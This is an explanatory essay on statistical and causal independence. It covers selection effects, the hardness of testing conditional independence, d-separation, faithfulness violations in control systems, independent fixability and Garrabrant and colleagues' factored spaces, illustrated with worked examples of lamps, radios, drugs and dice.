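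Lehrer and Wagner gave up the demand, arguing that independence is often an accident of the numbers. If horses a, b and c have probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 1/9 of winning a race, then "a or b wins" and "b or c wins" are independent, because 6/9 × 3/9 = 2/9, but this wouldn't matter to anyone betting on the race. They accepted that repeated trials are different, because people may have a reason in advance to assume that the trials are independent.

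The same arithmetic applies to pooled data. Suppose one mint makes pairs of coins that fit the first row of the table, another makes pairs that fit the second row, and somebody tosses 1,600 pairs from each. About 600 of the 3,200 pairs will land double heads, when we would expect about 800 if the two coins were independent. Anyone who didn't know about the two mints might look for a mechanism that keeps the coins from landing heads together. But if the pairs are sorted by mint, the two coins are independent within each group.

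Pooling can also hide dependence. If the two lamps always match in half the houses on a street and always differ in the other half, the record for the whole street can show each combination 25% of the time. Independence in pooled data therefore doesn't establish independence within any of the groups.

### Selecting cases

Selecting which cases to record can make independent variables dependent. Suppose that 10% of radios have a faulty battery and 10% have a faulty speaker, and that the two faults are independent. Of 10,000 radios, 100 have both faults, 900 have only the battery fault, 900 have only the speaker fault and 8,100 have neither. Owners take every radio with a fault to the repair shop and no others, so the shop sees 1,900.

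| | All radios | Radios at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Battery faulty, given a faulty speaker | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Battery faulty, given a good speaker | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 900 of 900 (100%) |

If a radio at the shop has a good speaker, its battery must be faulty. This dependence comes entirely from leaving out the radios that work, not from any change in the radios or error in the repairer's records. It is an example of a general rule about conditioning on a common effect.

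Selection emptied one cell of the table here, but it can make the variables dependent without doing so. If owners also brought in 900 of the working radios for a check, all four combinations would appear at the shop. Among the radios there, the battery would be faulty in 10% of those with a faulty speaker and 50% of those with a good speaker.

Independent variables stay independent after selection if the probability of recording each case is the product of a number that depends only on X and a number that depends only on Y. For example, if battery and speaker faults are independent, a shop that recorded half of the radios with faulty batteries and a tenth of the others, whatever the state of the speaker, would find no connection between the faults. This product form is also necessary for independence to survive selection when the variables start out independent and every combination of their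 values has positive probability.

### What tests can show

The standard test of independence from a sample is the permutation test. A statistician computes some measure of dependence, then repeatedly shuffles the Y values among the cases, which breaks any link between X and Y, and recomputes the measure after each shuffle. If the original figure is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. When X and Y are in fact independent, the test makes this mistake at most 5% of the time, whatever their distribution, provided that the cases are independent draws from that distribution.

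*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) presents a proof that a sequence of tests of this kind, one for each sample size, can eventually give the right answer for any distribution without ever exceeding the chosen rate of false alarms.

A weak dependence can take a long time to detect. In the house with the two lamps, a relay makes the kitchen lamp come on 49% of the time when the hall lamp is on and 51% of the time when it is off. A standard test would need about 19,600 evenings, or nearly 54 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A year's record could rule out only differences larger than about 10 percentage points. A test that fails to reject independence therefore puts an upper limit on how strong the dependence could be, but does not show that there is none.

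Conditional independence is harder to test. If Z has only a few values, you can group the cases by Z and test independence within each group. If Z is continuous, each value normally occurs only once, so there are no groups to test.

Shah and Peters proved that this difficulty has no general solution. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then its chance of detecting dependence is also at most 5%, for any dependent distribution and any sample size. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

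The proof starts with any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. It rounds X and writes the digits into Z, beginning at a very distant decimal place. (Shah and Peters use binary digits in the same way.) This barely changes Z, but X can now be read off from it, up to rounding, so Y gives no further information about X once Z is known. Adding a little noise keeps the variables continuous. The new distribution is conditionally independent, but its samples are so close to the originals that the test rejects almost equally often for both. A test that detected the original dependence more than 5% of the time would therefore also raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

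*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which A and B are each the thirtieth decimal digit of a normal variable C plus separate standard normal noise. The correlation between A and B is about 0.89, and C looks irrelevant to both. But A and B are independent given C, because they share only that digit, which C determines.

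The theorem holds even though, as Shah and Peters show, some dependent distributions are at least some fixed distance from every conditionally independent one. The problem is again averaging. A mixture of conditionally independent distributions, each with the information hidden in a different place, can come arbitrarily close to a dependent distribution.

Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters required. For each conditionally independent distribution, the rate of false alarms will fall to 5% or below as the sample grows, but there is no limit on how long that takes. Sutherland proved that no such test can eventually detect every kind of dependence, which had been an open question. For any such test, there are dependent distributions that it will detect barely more than 5% of the time, even as the sample grows. But Sutherland also constructed a test of this kind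 that detects every dependent distribution more than 5% of the time in the long run, and its chance of detection approaches 100% when the dependence exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

To do better, a statistician has to assume something about the distribution. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the main options, including using a known parametric model, knowing how X depends on Z, and assuming that the distributions of X and Y vary smoothly with Z. The smoothness assumption rules out the hidden digits. Knowing how X depends on Z is realistic if, for example, the experimenter assigned X at random.

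Shah and Peters's own method uses regression to predict X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. This controls false alarms if the predictions are accurate enough, which roughly means that the product of their two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. However, the method detects only dependence that shows up as an average covariance, so it would miss the relationship between X and X² in the first table of this section.

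In practice, inaccurate estimates are also the weak point. He and colleagues study a more flexible family of tests and find that a valid and powerful one is easy to construct when the true conditional averages given Z are known. When the averages are estimated, errors cause too many false alarms, and making the test more sensitive tends to make this worse. If such a test rejects conditional independence, X and Y may be dependent given Z, or the regression may have missed part of how they each depend on Z.

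## Would changing one variable change the other?

X has a causal effect on Y if some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. In symbols, P(Y | do(X = x)) differs from P(Y | do(X = x′)) for at least one pair of values x and x′. The definition assumes that the rest of the system works as before during the intervention, a condition philosophers call modularity.

Woodward notes in *Downward Causation and Levels* that a claim about an effect holds within some range of background circumstances. The choice of circumstances can decide whether changing one variable changes the other. In the house with the relay, where the kitchen switch is up half the time, an experiment that compared only how often the kitchen lamp is on would find no effect of the hall lamp, even with perfect randomisation. But if the experimenter keeps the kitchen switch up, the kitchen lamp is on exactly when the hall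 lamp is off.

Effects can also run in both directions. In Woodward's example, a monkey's rank in its troop and its serotonin level affect each other. Moving a low-ranking monkey to a weaker troop raises its rank and then its serotonin, while a drug that raises its serotonin also raises its rank. To show that neither of two variables affects the other, researchers therefore need two experiments, one changing each variable.

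People who call two variables "causally separate" may mean only that neither affects the other. Or they may mean that the variables are d-separated, which also rules out a common cause. Two lamps that respond to daylight don't affect each other, but they are not d-separated, because daylight influences both. In a correct causal graph, two variables that are d-separated without conditioning on anything cannot affect each other, because an effect would require a chain of arrows from one to the other, and d-separation rules that out.

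### How to check for d-separation

The rule applies to causal graphs without cycles. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that links them, whichever way the arrows point. Each variable in the middle of a path either blocks it or lets it through, depending on the arrows on either side and on which variables we condition on:

- **Chain, A → B → C:** B blocks the path if we condition on B. Otherwise it lets the path through.
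- **Fork, A ← B → C:** the same rule applies as for a chain.
- **Common effect, A → B ← C:** B blocks the path unless we condition on B or on one of its descendants, which are the variables that B affects directly or through others.

Two variables are d-separated, given the variables we condition on, if every path between them contains at least one variable that blocks it.

*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl 2013, first presented in 1988) illustrates the rule with a wet pavement. Rain wets the pavement and a wet pavement makes John slip, so once we know whether the pavement is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict whether he slips. A broken pipe can also wet the pavement. Rain and broken pipes are unrelated in general, but if we know the pavement is wet, learning that a pipe has burst makes rain less likely. The radios at the repair shop followed the same pattern,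 with the two faults as causes and a visit to the shop as their common effect.

For a longer example, suppose that the season influences both whether a garden sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Either one can wet the path, and a wet path tends to be slippery. The arrows are:

Season → Sprinkler, Season → Rain, Sprinkler → Wet, Rain → Wet, Wet → Slippery

| Question | Paths | d-separated? |
|---|---|---|
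| Sprinkler and Rain, given Season | Season blocks Sprinkler ← Season → Rain. Wet blocks Sprinkler → Wet ← Rain, because we condition on neither Wet nor Slippery. | Yes |
| Sprinkler and Rain, given Season and Slippery | Season still blocks the path through Season. Conditioning on Slippery, a descendant of Wet, opens the path through Wet. | No |
| Season and Slippery, given Wet | Wet blocks Season → Sprinkler → Wet → Slippery and Season → Rain → Wet → Slippery. | Yes |

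If we condition on nothing, Sprinkler and Rain are not d-separated, because the path through Season is open.

Descendants of a common effect matter because they carry information about it. Suppose that in summer the sprinkler runs on 50% of days and it rains on 20%, independently, and that the path is wet if either happens. The path is slippery on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. On slippery days when the sprinkler has run, the chance of rain is still 20%, because the sprinkler has already wetted the path. On slippery days when it has not run, the chance of rain is 0.16 / 0.24, or about 67%, even though the sprinkler has no influence on the weather.

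### From arrows to probabilities

The Markov condition connects a causal graph with probabilities. It states that each variable is independent of the variables it does not affect, given its direct causes. For the garden, this is equivalent to writing the joint distribution as a product with one term for each variable:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

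If each variable has two values, specifying this product takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers, while an arbitrary distribution of five such variables takes 31. A distribution fits the graph if it has this product form.

Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, note that the condition assumes that the graph includes every common direct cause of any two of its variables, except causes that never vary. If the residents follow the daylight, a graph with only the two lamps and no arrow between them omits a common cause and wrongly implies that the lamps are independent. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, adds that the condition does not apply to logically connected variables or to variables that describe a whole and its parts.

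Logic doesn't guarantee the Markov condition, even for suitable variables. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, treat it as a contingent fact about our world that makes causal reasoning possible. The main disputed exception is quantum entanglement, where measurements on distant particles can have correlations that are hard to attribute to any ordinary cause.

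The link between d-separation and independence is a mathematical theorem with two halves:

- **Soundness:** if Z d-separates X from Y in a graph, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph.
- **Completeness:** if Z does not d-separate X from Y, then X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one distribution that fits the graph.

Together, soundness and completeness mean that d-separation holds exactly when independence holds in every distribution that fits the graph. Geiger and Pearl credit soundness to Thomas Verma. They prove completeness by taking each pair that is not d-separated and constructing a distribution that fits the graph and makes the pair dependent. They also show that a single distribution can contain all of these dependences.

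If two variables are dependent in a distribution that fits the graph, then by soundness they are not d-separated. But they can be independent without being d-separated, because completeness guarantees only that variables that are not d-separated are dependent in some distribution that fits the graph, which may not be the one being studied.

### Effects without dependence, and the reverse

Suppose that doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients. Let U be how ill a patient is, X the dose and Y how well the patient recovers, each measured relative to the average. Let U, E1 and E2 be independent standard normal variables, where E1 and E2 stand for everything else that influences the dose and the recovery, and suppose that:

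X = U + E1

Y = X − 2U + E2

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = E1 − U + E2. The covariance of X and Y is therefore the variance of E1 minus the variance of U, which is 1 − 1 = 0. X and Y are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent. The hospital's records would show no relationship between dose and recovery, however many patients they covered.

Yet raising any patient's dose by 1 raises their recovery by 1. If an intervention sets the dose to x, illness no longer affects the dose, so Y becomes x − 2U + E2, which has an average of x. This benefit doesn't show in the records because the patients on higher doses were sicker to begin with, and the effects of dose and illness on recovery cancel exactly. It would be visible among equally ill patients.

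Now suppose that Y is the length of the patient's stay in hospital, that sicker patients stay longer, and that the drug makes no difference to the stay:

X = U + E1

Y = U + E2

The covariance is now 1 and the correlation is 0.5. Patients on higher doses stay longer, but changing someone's dose would not change how long they stay.

| Equation for Y | Average of Y among patients who received dose x | Average of Y if doctors set every dose to x |
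|---|---|---|
| Y = X − 2U + E2 | 0 | x |
| Y = U + E2 | x/2 | 0 |

Neither column determines the other, so records of dose and outcome alone cannot settle whether the dose has an effect.

### Faithfulness

Many methods for learning causal graphs from data rely on faithfulness, the assumption that a distribution has no independences beyond those its causal graph implies. This assumption excludes cases like the useful drug. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

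An assumption like faithfulness is hard to avoid. Weinberger explains that a graph in which every variable is directly linked to every other implies no independences, so it fits any distribution. Researchers who assume faithfulness can reject that graph as soon as they find an independence.

In the drug example, assuming faithfulness would lead researchers to the wrong graph. Suppose they have recorded illness, dose and recovery. Dose and recovery are independent, but illness is related to both, and dose and recovery become dependent given illness. The only graph faithful to this pattern makes illness the common effect of dose and recovery. A standard algorithm would therefore output a graph in which dose and recovery each affect how ill a patient is, and the drug has no influence on recovery. The researchers could not detect the error from the data, because the false graph matches every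 independence and dependence in them.

The usual defence is that such cancellation requires a coincidence. If we replace the 2 in the equation for recovery with a number c, the covariance of dose and recovery is 2 − c, which is zero only if c is exactly 2. If c were drawn from any continuous distribution, the probability that it equals 2 would be zero.

*Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek 2013, originally from 1995) generalises this argument to every graph whose variables have finitely many values. Each independence that the graph does not imply requires the probabilities to satisfy a polynomial equation, such as 2 − c = 0 here. Not all possible probabilities satisfy this equation, so its solutions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a curve has zero area. A graph has only finitely many such independences, so all the unfaithful cases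 together have zero volume.

Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, extend the conclusion to distributions of any form, continuous or discrete. They consider only changes after which the distribution still fits the graph, and they measure the size of a change by the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event. They prove that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful distribution faithful, and that a faithful distribution stays faithful under every sufficiently small change.

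These theorems concern exact independence, but researchers have only samples. Meek concludes that the interesting problems in learning from data come from near violations of faithfulness. If c is 1.9 instead of 2, the correlation between dose and recovery is about 0.04, and a standard test would need about 4,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The drug's effect on each patient is as large as before. A hospital with a few hundred patients would probably miss the correlation and, if it assumed faithfulness, might conclude that the drug was useless.

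### Systems that balance influences

The defence's other weakness is its assumption that natural processes set the numbers at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems with rational numbers. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but we meet them constantly because we don't pick numbers at random from a line. Likewise, organisms whose internal processes balance each other survive more often, so selection makes balanced values common.

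Andersen's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's saltiness varies greatly with the tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the balance of ions steady. The salt outside affects the cells in several ways, yet the saltiness outside and the ion balance inside are independent throughout the natural range, not just at one finely tuned value.

People also create such balances deliberately. Weinberger recounts the philosopher Daniel Steel's example of a city that improves its roads, expects drivers to speed as a result, and hires just enough police to offset the extra deaths. If the plan succeeds, the road improvements have no net effect on deaths, although they influence them through both speeding and policing.

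In the city's case, even an intervention would not reveal the influence if the road works automatically led to the hiring of police. The same is true of an example from Boeken and colleagues, in which opening a window makes a thermostat turn up the heating just enough to keep the room's temperature constant. An experimenter who opens the window at random will find no effect on the temperature unless they also hold the heating fixed. In the drug's case, setting the dose at random is enough because the offsetting influence comes from a common cause.

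Kennaway goes further and argues that control systems violate faithfulness without any fine tuning. In one simulation, a controller tries to hold a quantity at zero while a random disturbance pushes it around. The quantity is the sum of the disturbance and the controller's output, and the controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the remaining error. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

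| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The directly linked variables therefore appear unrelated, while the two with no direct link are almost perfectly correlated. A working controller produces this pattern because its output mirrors the disturbance, leaving only small fluctuations in the quantity it controls.

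It is open to dispute how much this counts against faithfulness. The controller and the quantity it controls form a loop, but the theorems above assume a graph without cycles. Weinberger reports an argument by Boone that such systems violate that assumption, not faithfulness. Weinberger thinks the violations of faithfulness are real and widespread but mostly harmless, because the right model depends on the time scale. Over hours, a model in which the weather has no effect on body temperature gives the right answers. Over seconds, a different model can show how heat disturbs body temperature and sweating corrects it.

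*Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* (2025) adds that typical feedback mechanisms do not hold variables exactly constant, and that forcing the variables to be constant would destroy the mechanism's function. A thermostat, for instance, can respond only after the temperature has changed. The resulting independence is therefore approximate, but as the hospital example shows, it can be just as misleading as exact independence in a sample of ordinary size.

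An effect can also average out because its direction varies. *When Dependence Disappears* gives the hypothetical example of a predator whose numbers are linked to the growth of its prey in one direction while the ecosystem is collapsing and in the opposite direction while it is recovering. If the two phases last equally long, the pooled data show almost no relationship. The paper argues that such cancellation is common in nonlinear systems and requires no precise tuning, though it notes that the independence will seldom be exact.

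The lamp on the staircase is an extreme case. If fair coins set the two switches, the lamp is independent of each switch taken alone, even though flipping either one always changes it. Ramazi and Kalantari (2026), in *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions*, show that the widely used PC algorithm can miss such relationships, as can versions that assume less than full faithfulness. They propose searching for the smallest sets of variables that show a dependence together but not individually.

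Someone who finds that X and Y are independent should therefore ask whether anything in the system keeps Y steady, and whether X's effect might change direction with circumstances. If neither seems likely, the independence is reasonable evidence that X has no effect on Y. It is very weak evidence in a system such as a thermostat or a living cell, which keeps some variables steady.

### Variables that nobody can set separately

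So far, we have assumed that it makes sense to intervene on each variable. Woodward proposes a requirement for this, called independent fixability. A set of variables meets it if interventions could set them to every combination of their individual values. This is joint variation independence applied to interventions. The interventions need only be possible in a broad sense, which is limited by logic, mathematics and the meanings of words but not by the causal relations within the system.

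Independent fixability is meant to ensure that causes are distinct from their effects. Saying "hello" loudly never happens without saying "hello", but the first does not cause the second, because the two can't be fixed independently. Nobody could make a person say "hello" loudly while also making them not say "hello".

The staircase lamp and its switches meet the requirement even though they are wired together, because someone could disconnect the lamp and then either light it from a battery or leave it off, whatever positions the switches are in.

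Total cholesterol and its components cannot all meet this requirement together. Suppose for simplicity that blood contains only two kinds of cholesterol, low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL). If LDL is 120 and HDL is 50, the total is 170. No drug or device could raise the total to 190 while holding LDL at 120 and HDL at 50, because the total is just their sum. LDL and HDL meet the requirement as a pair, but LDL and the total do not, because the total cannot be lower than LDL.

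Because of this failure, "set total cholesterol to 190" does not specify an experiment with a definite result. In the standard version of the example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. (Drugs that raise HDL have had disappointing results in trials, but the argument only needs the two kinds to have different effects.) Suppose a person's risk score is LDL − HDL, and a doctor wants to raise the total from 170 to 190. Adding 20 to LDL raises the score by 20, adding 20 to HDL lowers it by 20, and adding 10 to each leaves it unchanged.

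According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), this ambiguity once confused medical research. Experiments used different diets to change total cholesterol, and some found that a higher total increased heart disease while others found a reduction.

Using total cholesterol can also cause errors in methods that learn graphs from data. Casini and colleagues imagine that HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and the two kinds of cholesterol are independent. A researcher measures the diseases and total cholesterol, but not HDL or LDL separately. The diseases are independent, and each is related to the total. They become dependent given the total, because a patient with high cholesterol and no sign of the HDL disease probably has high LDL. An algorithm that assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness will get the causal direction backwards and output a graph in which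 the two diseases cause high cholesterol.

Some computed variables don't cause this trouble. Many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, but Woodward points out that almost all of them have the same effect on its pressure. Raising the temperature to 30 degrees is therefore a well-defined intervention, even though it doesn't specify how each molecule moves. Casini and colleagues likewise treat a variable as ill-defined only relative to a particular set of variables. By their definition, total cholesterol is well-defined in a model whose only other variable is how much dairy a person eats.

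### Can such variables share a model?

Philosophers disagree about whether a single causal model may contain variables that violate independent fixability. Some regard any such model as defective. For cholesterol, they would keep LDL and HDL in the model and compute the total afterwards. This causes little difficulty when researchers can measure the parts, but often they can't. Economists, for example, may have figures for a country's total imports but not for each firm's imports.

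Woodward has argued that models can include such variables under certain conditions. Much of the disagreement concerns the mind. Suppose a decision to wave depends on a brain state, so the decision cannot change unless the brain state does. On the usual definition, an intervention on the decision can affect the arm only through the decision. But any change to the decision also changes the brain state, which itself moves the arm, so no change to the decision counts as an intervention.

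Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* describes this as a conflict between Woodward's original theory and the view that mental properties have physical effects but are not reducible to physical properties. Several philosophers have responded by revising the definition of an intervention. One revision allows an intervention on the decision to change the brain state as well, because the decision cannot change unless the brain state does. The decision can then count as a cause, but no experiment could confirm that it has any effect of its own, since nobody can change the decision while holding the brain state fixed.

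Others change the models instead. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, point out that a standard model cannot include LDL, HDL and their total together, because it allows interventions on all three at once. They add constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values. They also add a new kind of intervention, which disconnects a variable from its equation without setting its value. Casini and colleagues keep the graph but draw two kinds of arrow, one for causes and one for the parts that make up a total. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space, in which a sum is a variable like any other.

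## What if one variable is computed from others?

When one variable is a function of others, such as a total or an average, causal graphs can give wrong answers about independence. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a list of numbers X, its mean Y, and a variable Z that equals Y plus independent noise. For example, X could be a student's marks on three papers, Y the average mark, and Z the figure that a careless clerk enters in the records. Three things are then true:

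- X and Z are independent given Y. Once we know the average, the separate marks don't help us predict what the clerk entered.
- Y and Z are independent given X. The marks determine the average, so the clerk's entry can't tell us anything more about it.
- Z is not independent of X and Y together. Students with better marks tend to have higher figures in the records.

No causal graph has d-separations that match all three facts. D-separation obeys a rule called intersection: if X is separate from Z given Y, and Y is separate from Z given X, then X and Y together are separate from Z. A graph that matched the first two facts would therefore contradict the third. The natural graph, X → Y → Z, doesn't match the second fact, because an arrow joins Y directly to Z and conditioning on X can't separate them.

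The example violates faithfulness whatever the probabilities of the marks are, because Y is their average by definition. The usual defence of faithfulness, that violations require a numerical coincidence, therefore doesn't apply.

### An earlier repair

Geiger, Verma and Pearl proposed a rule for such cases, called D-separation (with a capital D), in *Identifying Independence in Bayesian Networks* (1990). The graph marks which variables are functions of their direct causes. If the variables we condition on determine a marked variable, we treat that variable as if we had conditioned on it too.

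Suppose two clerks each copy the average and make separate errors. Their entries are independent given the three marks, because the marks determine the average. D-separation (with a capital D) detects this independence, but ordinary d-separation doesn't, because the path between the entries runs through the average and not through the marks.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that even D-separation does not cover their example of the mean. Whether they are right depends on how one applies the rule to the two variables being compared, which are at the ends of the path. If a determined variable counts as conditioned on even at the end of a path, the mean counts as known once we have the marks, and D-separation gives the right answer. It does not give the right answer if only variables in the middle of a path count.

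There is a more serious limitation, which Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, describes as leaving the functions "in general position". The graph records that a variable is a function of its direct causes, but not which function. Suppose we roll two dice and receive one of two reports:

- The first report gives the total.
- The second report states, for each die, whether it shows more than three.

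Both reports are functions of the two dice, so they have the same graph, with an arrow from each die to the report. D-separation therefore allows the dice to be dependent given either report. They are dependent given the total, because if the total is 7, each die determines the other. But they are independent given the second report, which d-separation doesn't detect. If we learn that both dice show more than three, knowing the first die doesn't help us predict the second.

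Even so, it can be useful to know that a function exists without knowing what it is. Chen and Darwiche, in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, study graphs that contain only this information. They find that this knowledge can let researchers calculate a causal effect that they could not otherwise calculate from their data, and that researchers can sometimes do without measurements of the computed variables.

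### Factored spaces and histories

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space. This is a finite set of states Ω written as a product:

Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ

Each Ωᵢ is a factor, or separate source of variation, and a state consists of one value from each factor. A distribution factorises over the space if the factors are independent, meaning that the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its n values. Every other variable is a function of the state, so sums, averages and comparisons are variables like any other.

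The history of a variable X is the smallest set of factors that determines it. There is always exactly one such set. If sets of factors J and K each determine X, then changing factors outside J can't change X, and neither can changing factors outside K, so the factors that J and K share are enough to determine X.

The table gives some histories for two spaces. The first has two coins, A and B, as its factors. The second has the three marks and the clerk's error, and we assume for simplicity that the marks are independent of each other.

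| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Coin A | Coin A |
| Whether the coins differ | Coin A, coin B |
| Whether both coins are heads | Coin A, coin B |
| First mark | First mark |
| Average of the second and third marks | Second mark, third mark |
| Average of all three marks | All three marks |
| Clerk's entry | All three marks, the error |
| Any constant | None |

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The first mark is structurally independent of the average of the other two, but not of the average of all three.

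### Conditioning on an event

If we condition on an event, the definition of history needs a further requirement. Suppose we know that the two coins match, so the only possible states are heads-heads and tails-tails. Either coin alone now determines coin A, so there is no longer a unique smallest set that does. If we took each coin as its own history, the coins would count as structurally independent, even though we could work out either one from the other.

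Garrabrant and colleagues therefore admit a set of factors J only if the event E that we condition on is itself a product:

E = E_J × E_rest

Here E_J is the set of values that the factors in J can take within E, and E_rest is the same for the remaining factors. In the terms used earlier, the factors in J must be variation independent of the others given E. The history of X given E is the smallest set of factors that meets this requirement and determines X within E.

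Coin A alone fails the requirement when the coins match. Each coin can still be heads or tails, so the product would contain four states, but E contains only two. The history of each coin given a match is therefore both coins, so the histories overlap, as they should.

X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value z that Z can take, their histories given Z = z have no factor in common. The dice show how the answer can vary with the condition:

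| What we know | History of the first die | History of the second die | Any common factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | First die | Second die | No |
| Both dice show more than three | First die | Second die | No |
| The total is 7 | Both dice | Both dice | Yes |
| The total is 12 | None | None | No |

If the total is 12, both dice must show six, so neither can vary and both histories are empty. But the dice are not structurally independent given the total, because their histories overlap when the total is 7, and one such value is enough to rule out structural independence. They are structurally independent given the second report, because each of its four possible values leaves three possible numbers for each die and allows all nine combinations.

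This definition of structural independence also matches all three facts in the example of the mean. Given the average, the history of the list of marks contains only marks, and the history of the clerk's entry contains only the error. Given the marks, the average can't vary, so its history is empty. Without conditioning, the history of the clerk's entry shares the marks with the histories of the other two variables.

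### Independence in every distribution

The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z, a condition on their histories, exactly when they are probabilistically independent given Z in every distribution that factorises over the space. The theorem generalises the soundness and completeness of d-separation to variables that can be functions of each other.

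One direction is easy when we condition on nothing. If the histories of X and Y share no factors, X and Y are functions of separate groups of independent factors, so they are independent.

The other direction uses the arithmetic of averaging. Suppose two events, F and G, are independent in every factorising distribution. Take two such distributions, P and Q, that differ only in the probabilities of a single factor, and let R be their average. R also factorises, because averaging has changed only one factor. Since F and G are independent under both P and Q, a short calculation gives:

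R(F and G) − R(F) × R(G) = ¼ × [P(F) − Q(F)] × [P(G) − Q(G)]

The left side must be zero because F and G are also independent under R. So at least one of the differences on the right must be zero, which means that changing the factor cannot have changed the probabilities of both F and G. (The pooled coins from the two mints obey the same formula. There both differences were ½ in size, with opposite signs, so the probability of double heads was 1/16 lower than independence would require.)

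Garrabrant and colleagues extend this argument to conditional probabilities and show that no factor can matter to both events. The hardest part of their proof is showing that an event's history contains exactly the factors that can change its conditional probability.

It isn't necessary to check every distribution. If X and Y are independent given Z throughout any open set of factorising distributions, however small, then they are structurally independent. An open set here is one that contains, along with each distribution, all the factorising distributions sufficiently close to it. The proof relies on the fact that independence is a polynomial equation:

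P(x, z) × P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) × P(z)

Suppose this holds for every distribution close to Q, and let P be any other factorising distribution. We can move from Q to P by giving each factor a mixture of its distributions under Q and P, with weights 1 − λ and λ, and raising λ from 0 to 1. With n factors, the probability of any event along the way is a polynomial in λ of degree at most n, so the difference between the two sides of the equation is a polynomial of degree at most 2n. This difference is zero for all small λ, because those distributions are close to Q. A polynomial with infinitely many roots is zero everywhere, so the equation also holds at λ = 1, where the distribution is P.

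Independence in one distribution may be due to the particular probabilities. If it persists as the probabilities of all the factors change, a structural explanation becomes much more likely.

### A coin and an exclusive-or

Let A and B be independent coins with values 0 and 1, and let C be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The relay between the two lamps worked this way, with the hall lamp as A, the kitchen switch as B and the kitchen lamp as C.

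If B is fair, A and C are unrelated in three senses, as those lamps were: all four combinations of their values can occur, they are probabilistically independent, and setting A doesn't change the distribution of C. But if we hold B fixed, changing A always changes C. The history of A is coin A and the history of C is both coins, so A and C are not structurally independent.

If B is instead 1 with probability 51%, like the kitchen switch that was up on 51% of evenings, then A and C are no longer independent, and setting A changes the distribution of C. All four combinations of A and C can still occur.

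Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to introduce structural independence, but they put the 51% bias on the wrong coin. They write that biasing the first coin makes it and the exclusive-or dependent, but it makes the second coin and the exclusive-or dependent instead. The first coin and the exclusive-or stay independent as long as the second coin is fair, because C then has a 50% chance of being 1 whatever A is. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem or the point of the example.

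A formula shows exactly when A and C are independent. If a is the probability that A = 1 and b is the probability that B = 1, their covariance is:

a × (1 − a) × (1 − 2b)

Because A and C have only two values each, they are independent exactly when this is zero, which happens only if b = ½ or coin A always lands the same way. The possible pairs (a, b) form a square, and the independent cases are two opposite edges and a line across the middle. Every region of the square, however small, therefore contains cases where A and C are dependent, which agrees with the result on open sets.

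Some encryption relies on this kind of independence, so it need not be rare in practice. To send a secret message of zeros and ones, the sender can generate an equally long key with fair coin tosses and transmit the exclusive-or of each message digit with the matching key digit. The sender uses fair tosses so that an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message's digits from the transmission, even though every digit affects it.

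### From a causal graph to a factored space

Any causal graph whose variables have finitely many values can be turned into a factored space. Garrabrant and colleagues create one factor for each variable and each combination of values of its direct causes. That factor specifies the value the variable takes when its direct causes have those values.

For the house where the residents go by the daylight, the graph has an arrow from daylight to each lamp if we leave out the switches. This produces five factors:

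- whether it is dark;
- what the hall lamp does if it is dark;
- what the hall lamp does if it is light;
- what the kitchen lamp does if it is dark;
- what the kitchen lamp does if it is light.

Each of the five factors has two values, so the space has 32 states. To find the state of the hall lamp, we check whether it is dark and then read the matching factor. If the first factor is "dark" with probability 50% and the others are "on" with probabilities 90%, 10%, 90% and 10%, we recover the original distribution of the lamps. The same procedure turns the garden with the sprinkler into 11 factors, one for each number needed to specify its distribution.

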